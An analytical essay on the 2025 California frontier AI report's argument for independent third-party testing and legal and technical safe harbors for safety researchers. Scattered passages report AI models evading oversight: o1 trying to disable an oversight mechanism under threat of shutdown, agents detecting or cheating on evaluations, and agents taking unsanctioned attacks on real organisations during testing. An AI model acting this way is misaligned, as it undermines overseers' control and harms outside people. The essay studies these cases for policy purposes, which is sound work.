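# Third-party risk assessment and researcher safe harbors in California's frontier AI report

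## The report and its argument for outside checks

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), is a study of how California might govern the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom asked the group for advice, and released the final version on 17 June 2025. Much of the report covers what AI companies should publish about their models, how employees can safely report wrongdoing, and how the state would learn of accidents. The Working Group also argues that publication by the companies is not enough, and that people with no ties to them should test the models for dangers.

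### Origin and status

The request came after Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from very large AI models. In his veto message, Newsom accepted the need for safety rules but objected to any solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted this passage in its analysis of the successor bill, SB 53.

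That same month Newsom asked three people for something based on more research: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. They led the project, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers.

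The Working Group put a draft online in March 2025 and asked for comments. It received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The final version summarises the criticisms without naming the critics and identifies where the Working Group changed its text. It does not endorse any bill and has no legal force.

### Who counts as a third party

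A foundation model is an AI model that takes a great deal of data and computing power to build and can be used for many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time, so the set of models that qualify changes quickly. The report's examples from March 2025 include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the US company Anthropic, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newer models have long since overtaken both.

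Bommasani and colleagues sort the testing of such models by who does it. In first-party evaluation, the company that builds the model, called the developer, tests it. In second-party evaluation, the developer hires a contractor to test it. In third-party evaluation, outsiders with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer test it, so even a respected testing firm is a second party if the developer pays it. The Working Group wants developers to disclose whether they pay their outside testers and whether they limit what those testers may publish.

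An audit checks whether a company follows its own safety plan or a set standard, which an auditor might do without testing the model. Some commenters used "audit" for both activities, and the Working Group does not always distinguish them clearly either.

### Two reasons to distrust a developer's account

The report acknowledges that frontier developers know more about their models than anyone else does, and that any sensible policy has to draw on that knowledge. But it argues that there are two gaps in what the public can learn from developers.

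One reason for outside checks is that developers don't know enough about their own technology. People are adopting it quickly, in settings that no developer can foresee, and the methods for testing it are immature. A company that releases a model for free download may never find out what people do with it. The Working Group writes that developers on their own are "simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology". More disclosure cannot solve this problem, because a company can only disclose what it knows.

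Developers also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about a danger or understate it, because their investors expect a return and their rivals may move faster. Requiring them to publish information helps, but a company that writes its own disclosures can still slant them. The Working Group proposes a "trust but verify" approach, which takes developers' expertise seriously but has someone with no stake in the product check their claims.

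Bommasani and colleagues tend to treat these two gaps, ignorance and concealment, as one, but they need different remedies. More testers, and more varied ones, help against ignorance, and a developer acting in good faith should welcome them. Countering concealment depends on the testers' independence, and almost all the historical evidence in the report is about concealment.

### Tobacco and oil

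By the early 1950s medical researchers had tied smoking to lung cancer, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The tobacco companies' internal research showed the same link, but in public they stressed uncertainty and funded organisations that would reliably call for more studies. "Doubt is our product," one executive stated. The US Surgeon General formally confirmed the link in 1964, but the first regulation, in 1966, required only a single mild line on the packet. The companies had lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general for an estimated $200 to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

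The oil industry is a similar case. A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, a trade body, linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and possibly melting ice caps. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down climate risk, six months after an engineer warned its internal task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Meanwhile, scientists at Exxon were forecasting global warming with what the Working Group called "63%-83% accuracy".

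That phrase slightly garbles the finding, which is that 63 to 83% of the projections Exxon's scientists reported turned out to be accurate. A separate measure, the "skill score", shows how close the forecasts came. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, in *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew*, projections that the company's own scientists modelled scored about 75%, after a correction for actual carbon dioxide levels. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 28 and 81% on the same test. So the company's forecasts were good by the standards of the day, and its public statements contradicted them.

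The tobacco and climate histories show that a company can know of a grave hazard, deny it for decades and delay regulation by doing so. They are much weaker evidence that third-party assessment would fix the problem, because policymakers already had much of the evidence that the Working Group writes such assessment could have given them. Outside scientists published correct findings about tobacco, but the industry drowned them out. Academic climate projections matched Exxon's, some of which came from peer-reviewed publications rather than internal documents, according to Skeptical Science, a website on climate research.

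Scattered journal articles do seem a poor substitute for assessors with access to company files and some official standing, as a defender of the report could argue. But supporting that argument requires a case in which such assessors existed and changed the outcome, and neither tobacco nor oil is one. The closest example in the report is a short passage on pesticides, where government agencies evaluate the toxicity of products, but the Working Group uses it mainly to draw a lesson about combining grants with fines.

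The Working Group looked for cases in which regulation could have changed the outcome. This is a reasonable way to find lessons, but it doesn't show how often they apply. Judging whether outside assessment generally works would also require cases from industries whose firms volunteered what they knew, and from industries whose independent assessors missed the danger. Some commenters similarly complained that the cases were mostly policy successes and left out the failures. Bommasani and colleagues do grant that no two such situations are "ever entirely parallel".

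Other commenters objected to the comparison with tobacco and oil firms. They said AI companies do far more than those firms ever did, since they publish safety reports and frameworks, release some models openly and invite outsiders to attack their systems. The Working Group replies that it does not suggest AI companies share those firms' motives, and that it remains to be seen whether AI companies will keep their public commitments.

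This reply understates the commenters' point, because much of the report's evidence that frontier models are becoming dangerous comes from the developers' own documents. OpenAI, for instance, published the finding that its o1 model tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of tests when led to believe it faced shutdown. A cigarette company in the 1950s probably would not have published a comparable finding about its own product.

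Still, the case for verification holds even if developers have good motives, because each has a financial stake in the answer and decides for itself what to publish. Researchers have measured how much developers publish.

### What developers disclose

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, begun in 2023, academics score AI companies each year on 100 indicators of how much they tell the public. The Working Group relied on the 2024 edition, in which developers averaged 47% on risks, 31% on mitigations (measures against those risks) and 15% on downstream impact (what happens once people use the models). The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), was published in December 2025.

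| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that filed their own report | 14 | 7 |
| Average total score (out of 100) | 58 | 40.69 |
| Risks | 47% | 32% |
| Mitigations | 31% | 37% |
| Downstream impact | 15% | 29% |

The scores in the two columns are not directly comparable. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 are new, 36 are altered versions of old ones and 9 are unchanged. Some are deliberately stricter. For example, companies used to earn a point for almost any clear description of what their model could do, but now must list the abilities they specifically trained it for. The sample also changed. Every company in the 2024 edition had filed a report, often with information it had never published before, whereas the researchers had to assemble the record from public sources for 6 of the 13 companies in 2025.

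The average therefore fell partly because developers disclosed less, and partly because the test was harder and developers cooperated less with it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an announcement from the institute that Li co-directs, includes a similar caution below its headline. The apparent gains on mitigations and impact call for the same caution, since only one impact indicator was kept from the earlier editions. Some of the decline in disclosure is real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer and one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

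The 2025 edition is more useful as a snapshot. Only 4 of the 13 companies tested their model for risks before release and published the results when they released it. Three published evidence on whether their mitigations work. Only IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to rerun its risk tests. To know whether one of the other twelve companies' models is dangerous, a reader must either trust the company or run new tests. This finding is probably the best available support for moving from disclosure to verification, and it came out six months after the report.

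The Index is limited as evidence here because it rewards disclosure and does not measure safety, so a candid company with a dangerous model could score well. It is also not independent of the report. Bommasani and Percy Liang, a senior adviser to the Working Group, are authors of both. This overlap is not a serious problem, since the indicators are public and companies can contest their scores, but it is slightly awkward in an argument for independent checks.

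### What outsiders would add

The Working Group says third-party evaluation has three strengths: scale, diversity and independence. It cites no source for any of these claims in the passage where it makes them.

The report asserts that "thousands of individuals are willing to engage in risk evaluation", far more than any company employs or hires. This is plausible, but the only count it gives nearby is of the roughly 350 researchers and advocates who signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection for such work. Having many outside evaluators also helps less if they can use only the public version of a model.

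The report also argues for diversity among testers, because a developer's staff often come from different places and backgrounds than the people AI harms most, and so miss things that others would notice. The 2025 Index offers slight support for this. Nine of the 13 companies publish a list of the risks they considered, and Wan and colleagues caution that those lists may be narrower than the ones civil society or policymakers would draw up. This does not show that a more varied group of testers finds more flaws. An experiment could settle the question fairly cheaply by giving both kinds of team the same model and counting the flaws each one finds, but the report cites no such experiment.

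Third parties are independent partly by definition, since the term means people without ties to the developer, but the claim that they give more reliable answers needs evidence. The historical cases provide some, though it is more specific than the Working Group acknowledges. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming about as well as academics did, despite their employer's interests, and the company distorted the science when it addressed the public. This suggests that outsiders matter more because they are free to report a risk than because they measure it better. Outsiders have interests too, and the Working Group says that policy must get the incentives right for auditors as well as developers.

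### What developers would gain

Bommasani and colleagues also try to persuade the companies, first by arguing that outside checks would lower their legal exposure. A developer that can point to verified good practice should fare better in court than one whose practices come to light only through a lawsuit. Their evidence is the tobacco settlement, which shows that concealment can end in ruinous litigation but not that candour would have cost less.

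By contrast, Wan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the California report, write that reporting risks "could increase liability and the likelihood of lawsuits". Both statements can be true, since disclosure might protect a careful company and expose a careless one. But in that case the companies with the most to hide have the most reason not to disclose, and the promise of lower liability will not persuade them to do so voluntarily.

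The second benefit the report offers is a "race to the top". Once safety practices are public and verified, the Working Group reasons, any company that cuts corners will stand out and attract scrutiny, so all of them will compete to do better. The report gives no example of this. The Index, which has ranked developers publicly since 2023, is about the closest thing to a trial, and its results are not encouraging. Scores in the 2025 edition run from 14 to 95. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five companies it covers that belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, all landed in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little reward in a high one. On many topics, the researchers do not expect market forces to bring improvement.

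The Working Group expects a race to the top to follow from verified disclosure of safety practices across the whole industry. The Index ranks openness, participation is voluntary, and nobody outside the companies verifies their disclosures, so its results don't refute the Working Group. They do suggest that publicity alone mostly leads companies to avoid the bottom of the ranking, and that any further improvement would have to come from verification or a legal requirement.

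## What outside assessors need and what hinders them

Before an outside assessment of a frontier model can start, somebody has to choose the assessor and pay for the work. The assessor then needs a version of the model, enough time and computing power to examine it, reliable methods, and freedom to publish. Bommasani and colleagues discuss obstacles at most of these steps. They also relay complaints from commenters on the draft that third-party evaluation is an immature field without proper standards or a science of measurement, and that evaluators have trouble getting access to models.

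### Choosing and paying the assessor

A tester who depends on a developer for money has a reason to keep the developer happy. The Working Group wants such payments disclosed to the public, partly because people may read any outside test as an assurance of safety. It does not settle who would pay a tester who takes no money from the developer. Some commenters asked for public funding for AI research and pointed out that researchers lack computing power, but the Working Group listed those comments under topics outside its scope.

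There is some evidence for the worry about payment. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of New York City's audit law for hiring software, cites research on air quality that found fabricated data from both regulated firms and third-party auditors.

The California report's example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for scoring AI models. The research institute Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, with problems by more than 60 mathematicians. In December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, far more than any earlier model. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports.

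Epoch AI later gave the details in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. It asked before the November launch and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

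The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one contractor wrote that most contributors seemed to believe the problems would stay private and only Epoch would run the test.

*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch published its own o3 result on 18 April 2025, the month OpenAI released the model. The score was about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, so the discrepancy doesn't mean OpenAI lied. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems (180 from the first version of the benchmark, where Epoch used 290 from a later one).

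Bommasani and colleagues describe this episode as a "pre-deployment assessment" of o3 by Epoch, which appears to be wrong. The December score was OpenAI's own, and Epoch's clarification doesn't mention Epoch testing o3 before release. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer quotes Epoch's Elliot Glazer as saying that Epoch was still building a set of unseen problems and would "be able to test their model" with it. The Working Group seems to have treated OpenAI's test before release and an outsider's test afterwards as one.

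The corrected story supports the report's point better. Before o3 came out, the public had a score from the developer on a benchmark that carried an outside institute's name. The developer had paid for the benchmark and held most of the answers. In the report's terms, this was first-party testing with a second party's materials.

The evidence does not suggest that developers' scores are generally inflated. Epoch AI ran GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, on models released between 2023 and 2025, and most of its results closely matched the developers' published scores. But outsiders can repeat GPQA, so a company that exaggerated its score would risk getting caught. Outsiders can't repeat most tests for dangerous abilities, because developers rarely release the materials needed to rerun them.

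### Getting access before release

The Working Group treats access mainly as a problem of permission. It reasons that most major models are already available to the public, either online or as a download, but developers' terms of service can expose testers to a ban or a lawsuit. For testing before release, it asks developers to publish how much time and what depth of access they gave outsiders, but sets no minimum for either.

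In its comment, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties nonprofit, praised the draft's support for outside researchers but said the draft left out "a crucial class of independent assessments", those that third parties perform before release. It wanted the Working Group to consider how to encourage developers to grant access before release. This criticism seems right to me only if access after release comes too late, which it often does, because a developer cannot take back a model once people can download it.

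The final version lists no such incentive among its changes. The chapter on accident reporting comes closest. It suggests that a developer could be excused from some reporting duties if enough verifiable testing were done before release, by its own staff or by outsiders, and the developer published a summary.

Outside assessors often need more than the public version of a model, as a recent UK government test illustrates. The UK's AI Security Institute built a practice computer network called Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in, and set three OpenAI models to attack it. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

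A tester using the public version might have seen only refusals, which would not show whether the model was unable to attack a network or just declining to. The institute cautions that its results do not describe the public version, which has safeguards. Testing with safeguards and testing without them are both useful, but outsiders cannot switch off the safeguards on a closed model, so the institute's test presumably depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

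Developers cooperate with the AI Security Institute voluntarily, as the institute said in September 2025 of its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI. It has since announced agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and in November 2025 it reported on tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. This is much more outside testing than the Working Group's more pessimistic passages might suggest, but the tester was a government body with a large technical staff, and a developer that disliked the results could stop taking part.

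Findings from early access also become outdated as developers update their models. The Center for Democracy & Technology points out that developers increasingly release small, frequent updates that may each seem too minor to merit a new safety document but together can change a model considerably. It suggests reports at regular intervals as well as at major releases.

### Running the tests

The Working Group and its critics largely agree about the quality of the tests themselves. Bommasani and colleagues call current techniques "nascent and ad hoc" and say that no common standard exists for measuring how much AI adds to what people can already do. The Center for Democracy & Technology adds that even a developer acting in good faith may run a flawed test. It cites a March 2025 case in which Epoch's FrontierMath score for OpenAI's o3-mini differed substantially from OpenAI's own. It proposes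 that developers publish enough detail for independent experts to repeat the tests, rather than just a label such as "medium risk", which would tell those experts very little.

The AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing power an AI agent may use changes its measured ability, and even how fast the field appears to be advancing. Without a standard for these limits, two honest testers can reach different answers about the same model, which may partly explain what happened with o3. An assessor with a few days and a small budget will also tend to miss things that a patient attacker would find.

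The Working Group warned that models can often detect when they are being tested, so a test might underestimate the harm they could do once released. It called these effects benign for now, but the problem looks more pressing since then. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described an agent that, from inside a sealed test environment, worked out the institute's name and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. In July the institute reported cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating is a different problem from detecting a test, and it can raise or lower a score, but either one means that an assessor has to read what the model did and cannot rely on the score.

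Few organisations can do all this, though some private firms can. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, Irregular tested the model against real software and hardware and found that it solved 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular has also worked with the UK institute, so the pool of testers is smaller than a list of published evaluations suggests. The volunteers the Working Group hopes to recruit could find many kinds of flaw, but most could not run tests like these.

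Bommasani and colleagues say that states could use the technical infrastructure and expertise of federal AI institutions to run standardised evaluations. They also suggest that testing by the US and UK institutes might help policymakers decide which evaluations to trust. This is a sensible way to get expertise, since California would struggle to build an equivalent laboratory quickly. The capacity exists, as the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, showed in July 2026 when they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

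A government institute is a weaker answer to the other obstacles. A state cannot direct a federal agency, and federal policy changes. The report mentions President Biden's executive order on AI, which the next administration rescinded. The institute's expertise also does not give it a right of access, and it offers little of the scale or diversity that the Working Group gives as reasons for wanting third parties.

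Work on common methods is under way. An international network of government institutes met in Seoul in 2026 to continue outlining best practice for evaluations, and in October the AI Security Institute set out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need. But best practice is looser than a standard that an auditor could hold a company to, and the network's published summaries still list "open questions" alongside areas of agreement.

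### Secrecy and security

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what outsiders see and publish, since rivals could learn their trade secrets and criminals could learn how to misuse their models. The Working Group replies that the industry is not yet at the "Pareto frontier", the point at which gaining more of one good thing means losing some of another. It argues that because norms are so immature, companies could be more open with little or no harm to trade secrets or security.

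The report distinguishes between information that can be made public and information better shared with fewer people. Competitors already know some of what developers keep from the public, so publishing it would do developers little harm. Developers could give more sensitive commercial information to the government alone, provided the government can keep it secure. General facts about a risk can be public, while details of a specific weakness should first go to those able to fix it.

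The argument holds up fairly well for disclosure. Telling the public who paid for FrontierMath and who had the answers would hardly have revealed a trade secret. The Foundation Model Transparency Index also supports it, since at least one company evidently found near-complete disclosure acceptable. That company's commercial position may differ from OpenAI's or Google's, so the comparison is limited.

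Companies already have much of the information that the Working Group wants published, but giving outsiders access for a serious test takes staff time and computing power and may delay a release. Testing can also go wrong. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned attack through the software supply chain. On 1 October it described security changes to its evaluations and said that work remained.

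If a specialist government laboratory can lose control of a test, a developer has some reason to hesitate before giving a smaller group a model without safeguards. That risk is a stronger argument for secure facilities and careful vetting than for refusing access. But these measures cost money, which the claim that openness is nearly free leaves out.

### Companies that decide whether a rule applies

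Even a well-equipped assessor needs a company that accepts that it must be assessed. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule may fail if each company decides for itself whether the rule applies, citing New York City's experience with Local Law 144. Since July 2023, this law has required employers that use certain software in hiring or promotion to get an annual independent audit for race and gender bias, post the results, and notify applicants.

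Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search for these documents as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, randomly sampled from a list of mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The researchers checked the findings and wrote to employers to catch anything the students had missed.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to applicants |
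|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Nobody outside the companies can know whether the 95% of employers with no posted audit were breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". An employer might not use such software, might still be looking for an auditor, might have decided to keep a bad result private, or might have concluded that the law doesn't apply. The city's definition depends on how much weight an employer gives the software's output, so two employers with identical software can have different obligations. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

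The published audits look suspiciously good. US regulators' rule of thumb is that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios fell below 80%. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below it, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The researchers say their data fit the explanation that employers hid bad results but cannot prove it.

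*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the rules for New York City's AI hiring law leave auditors to work out how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect. The employer's auditor usually cannot see inside the vendor's system. Enforcement has also been poor. The city agency in charge reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The New York State Comptroller reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

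Frontier AI should be easier in one respect, because its developers are few and well known. The difficulty is in checking whether a model meets the threshold that brings it under a rule. The Working Group notes that outsiders may be able to reproduce a risk evaluation, but that checking how much computing power went into a model may require monitoring the machines, and the size of its training data may be impossible to observe. It therefore finds thresholds based on risk evaluations promising. But outsiders can reproduce these evaluations only with adequate access to the model, and developers currently decide whether they get it.

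## How a safe harbor for researchers would work

Anyone with an account can question most leading AI models, but the terms of service often forbid the questions that would expose a dangerous flaw. To learn whether a model would help someone build a weapon, for example, a tester has to try to get that help from it. Developers ban such attempts to stop criminals, but the ban also applies to researchers.

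Bommasani and colleagues want to remove this obstacle with a researcher safe harbor, a promise or rule that nobody will punish people for testing a model in good faith. The idea comes from computer security, where many companies already make such promises. In the final version, the Working Group clarified that the safe harbor would protect outside researchers, not developers.

### What developers forbid

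OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" but allow "model evaluation and benchmarking" within limits. So a researcher may measure how good a model is at mathematics, but apparently needs an invitation to test whether its safeguards hold. OpenAI can make exceptions for particular partners, case by case.

Individual ChatGPT users also accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which forbid bypassing "safety mitigations" or extracting the model's answers automatically. Businesses and programmers have separate terms. The ban on automatic extraction rules out most large-scale testing, because entering thousands of test questions by hand is impractical. OpenAI can suspend users who break these rules, and they can appeal only to OpenAI.

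OpenAI (2026) began a program in March that rewards outsiders who report certain safety flaws, such as planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent in at least half of attempts. The program excludes jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, except in private campaigns that researchers must apply to join. OpenAI also runs a network of outside testers, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Because OpenAI selects the members and commissions their work, they are second-party testers in the California report's terms. Some are commissioned for only five to ten hours a year.

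### How much research the terms prevent

The main evidence comes from *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed the policies of seven developers. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) Longpre and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often.

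The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers. It describes only one case, in which Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the paper, showed that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon ran to hundreds of dollars, and it banned credit cards and email addresses, which made new accounts hard to open.

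Longpre and colleagues' evidence for the wider effect on research comes from informal discussions among themselves and with people they know. To stay out of trouble, some researchers chose milder attacks than the ones they thought important to test. Many preferred Meta's Llama models, partly because a tester who downloads a model has no account to lose. Participants also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an applicant get into its access programs.

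This is good evidence that suspensions happened but weak evidence of how much research they prevented. The paper gives no count of the people consulted. As its authors acknowledge, the sample leaves out everyone who decided against testing, the group most important to a study of deterrence. They also note that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax and cite a long list of published attacks on models whose terms prohibited such attacks. Their closest example of legal action by an AI developer is OpenAI's argument, in a copyright case, that the *New York Times* had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence.

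Researchers publish a lot of this work despite the terms. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that much of it comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they assess, and that less connected researchers may not dare to do it, but they give no figures. If they are right, the terms narrow the range of people who test models more than they reduce the number of tests. That would still matter to the Working Group, which values diversity and independence.

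The Working Group quotes this memo to support its claim that companies deter safety research. Two of the group's members, Bommasani and Liang, co-wrote the 2024 paper. A survey of researchers who planned a test and then dropped it would be better evidence, and would not be very hard to run.

### Two kinds of protection

The Working Group endorses a safe harbor in a few sentences. Longpre and colleagues describe it in detail in their paper, where they ask developers to make two voluntary commitments. Several of them also wrote the March 2024 open letter calling for a safe harbor, which more than 350 people signed.

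Under a legal safe harbor, a developer promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its published rules. The developer treats the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which lets companies sue people who access a computer without permission. It also gives up claims under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. It waives any terms of service that conflict with the promise. If someone else sues the researcher, the developer makes it known that the research was in good faith.

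The safe harbor commitments don't oblige a developer to pay a researcher's legal bills. Bommasani et al. and Longpre et al. both write that a safe harbor would "indemnify" safety research, but that word is too strong, because indemnifying people means covering their losses.

A technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts. The developer promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, and it reinstates any it has wrongly suspended. Universities, nonprofits or a public body could approve researchers on the developer's behalf to prevent favouritism. Each organisation would have traceable access keys and be responsible for any misuse. Meta has tried something similar with social media data, using the University of Michigan as the intermediary. A developer unwilling to let others help decide who gets approved could instead publish its criteria and offer appeals,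 ideally to an independent reviewer.

An appendix to the paper sketches how a safe harbor might work. Researchers register their names, institution, access key, topics and dates in advance. When the developer's monitoring flags an account, staff look for a registration, and if there is none, they can suspend the account. Otherwise, they check whether the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, whether the flagged requests fit the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. Registered researchers can appeal a suspension, with a time limit of perhaps 30 days.

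In return, researchers must not disrupt systems, harm users, or access other people's data. They must report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a biologist at a small college notices that an oddly worded series of questions gets a chatbot to explain how to make a virus more infectious. One answer proves little, so she needs to repeat the questions many times, vary the wording, and check whether the advice is correct.

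Without a safe harbor, a researcher breaks the developer's terms each time she repeats a test that exposes a flaw. The developer may suspend her account after a few attempts, and she would lose a tool she uses for other work. Reporting the flaw means admitting to a breach of contract, so she may well decide not to report it, and the flaw would remain until somebody else finds it.

With only a legal safe harbor, a researcher who found a flaw in a model could report it without fear of a lawsuit, but the developer could still close her account. She would have one alarming transcript and could not show how often the flaw appears or check that a fix works. With only a technical safe harbor, she could register the project and finish the tests, but the developer could threaten to sue when she prepared to publish. With both, she could test, report the flaw, wait out the agreed period and publish.

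A developer's safe harbor would not require it to fix the flaws researchers find. It also would not protect researchers from prosecution, because a company can waive only its own claims. The risk of prosecution matters most for image and video models, because producing evidence of a flaw can be a crime in some places. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue clear guidelines for such tests and, where appropriate, offer safe harbors of their own.

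### What security researchers already have

In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the federal anti-hacking law. The department defines this research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote security or safety. The policy applies to federal prosecutors and does not stop a company from suing.

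Companies fill that gap by authorising research in advance. GitHub, which hosts software projects, treats work that follows its research policy as authorised under the anti-hacking and copyright laws. It also promises not to pursue civil or criminal action over good-faith violations of the policy.

AI safety testing fits the definition badly because the definition depends on a security flaw. Someone who breaks into a server and reads other people's chats has clearly found one. It is less clear that someone has found one by getting a chatbot to recommend rejecting job applicants of a certain race, since they only typed a question into a box that is open to everyone. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with friendly hackers, told CyberScoop that the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne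 had pressed the department for guidance on AI but had not received any as of January 2026.

Company policies often make the same distinction. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and other unsafe model behaviour from its policy on security vulnerabilities and sends reports of them elsewhere. It explained on its original bug bounty page, quoted by TechTarget, that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This is a fair reason not to pay researchers per bug, but it hardly justifies withholding legal protection, because a company can promise not to sue whether or not anyone can fix the flaw.

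Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) write in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that none of the seven developers fully protected outside testers, but they list three partial exceptions. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models if testers disclosed the results properly. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some model research after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, and Anthropic later began paying for jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as biological weapons. It is unclear how OpenAI's extension fits with its present ban on unsolicited safety testing.

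### The request for a copyright exemption

The US Copyright Office considers exemptions to Section 1201 every three years. Security researchers already had one when a 2023 petition asked for another to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. Supporters wanted it to cover safety and trustworthiness too. According to Klyman and colleagues, the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner both endorsed such an exemption.

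In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against the request, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, did not grant it. The Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from Section 1201, so an exemption would not solve them. The 2024 memo had already said that an exemption alone would not be enough, because researchers could still face claims under the anti-hacking law. The Office's reasoning helps the case for a safe harbor, because a safe harbor deals directly with accounts and contracts.

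### What the Working Group leaves open

The report says that evaluators need "permission from developers" but doesn't say whether California should ask developers to grant it or require them to. In their 2025 brief, which Bommasani co-wrote, Klyman and colleagues say outright that policymakers should mandate safe harbors if companies do not adopt them. They point out that the European Union already mandates protections for independent research on social media platforms.

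Voluntary action looks unreliable. In July 2023, leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. A year later, according to the 2024 memo, several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to. California has not compelled them to, since SB 53 contains no researcher safe harbor.

A safe harbor also needs someone to judge whether a researcher acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over this in their security safe harbors, which gives little protection to a researcher whose results embarrass the company. Longpre and colleagues propose that researchers justify their conduct in court if necessary. But OpenAI sends most disputes with individual users to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days, so a court might never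 decide whether the researcher acted in good faith.

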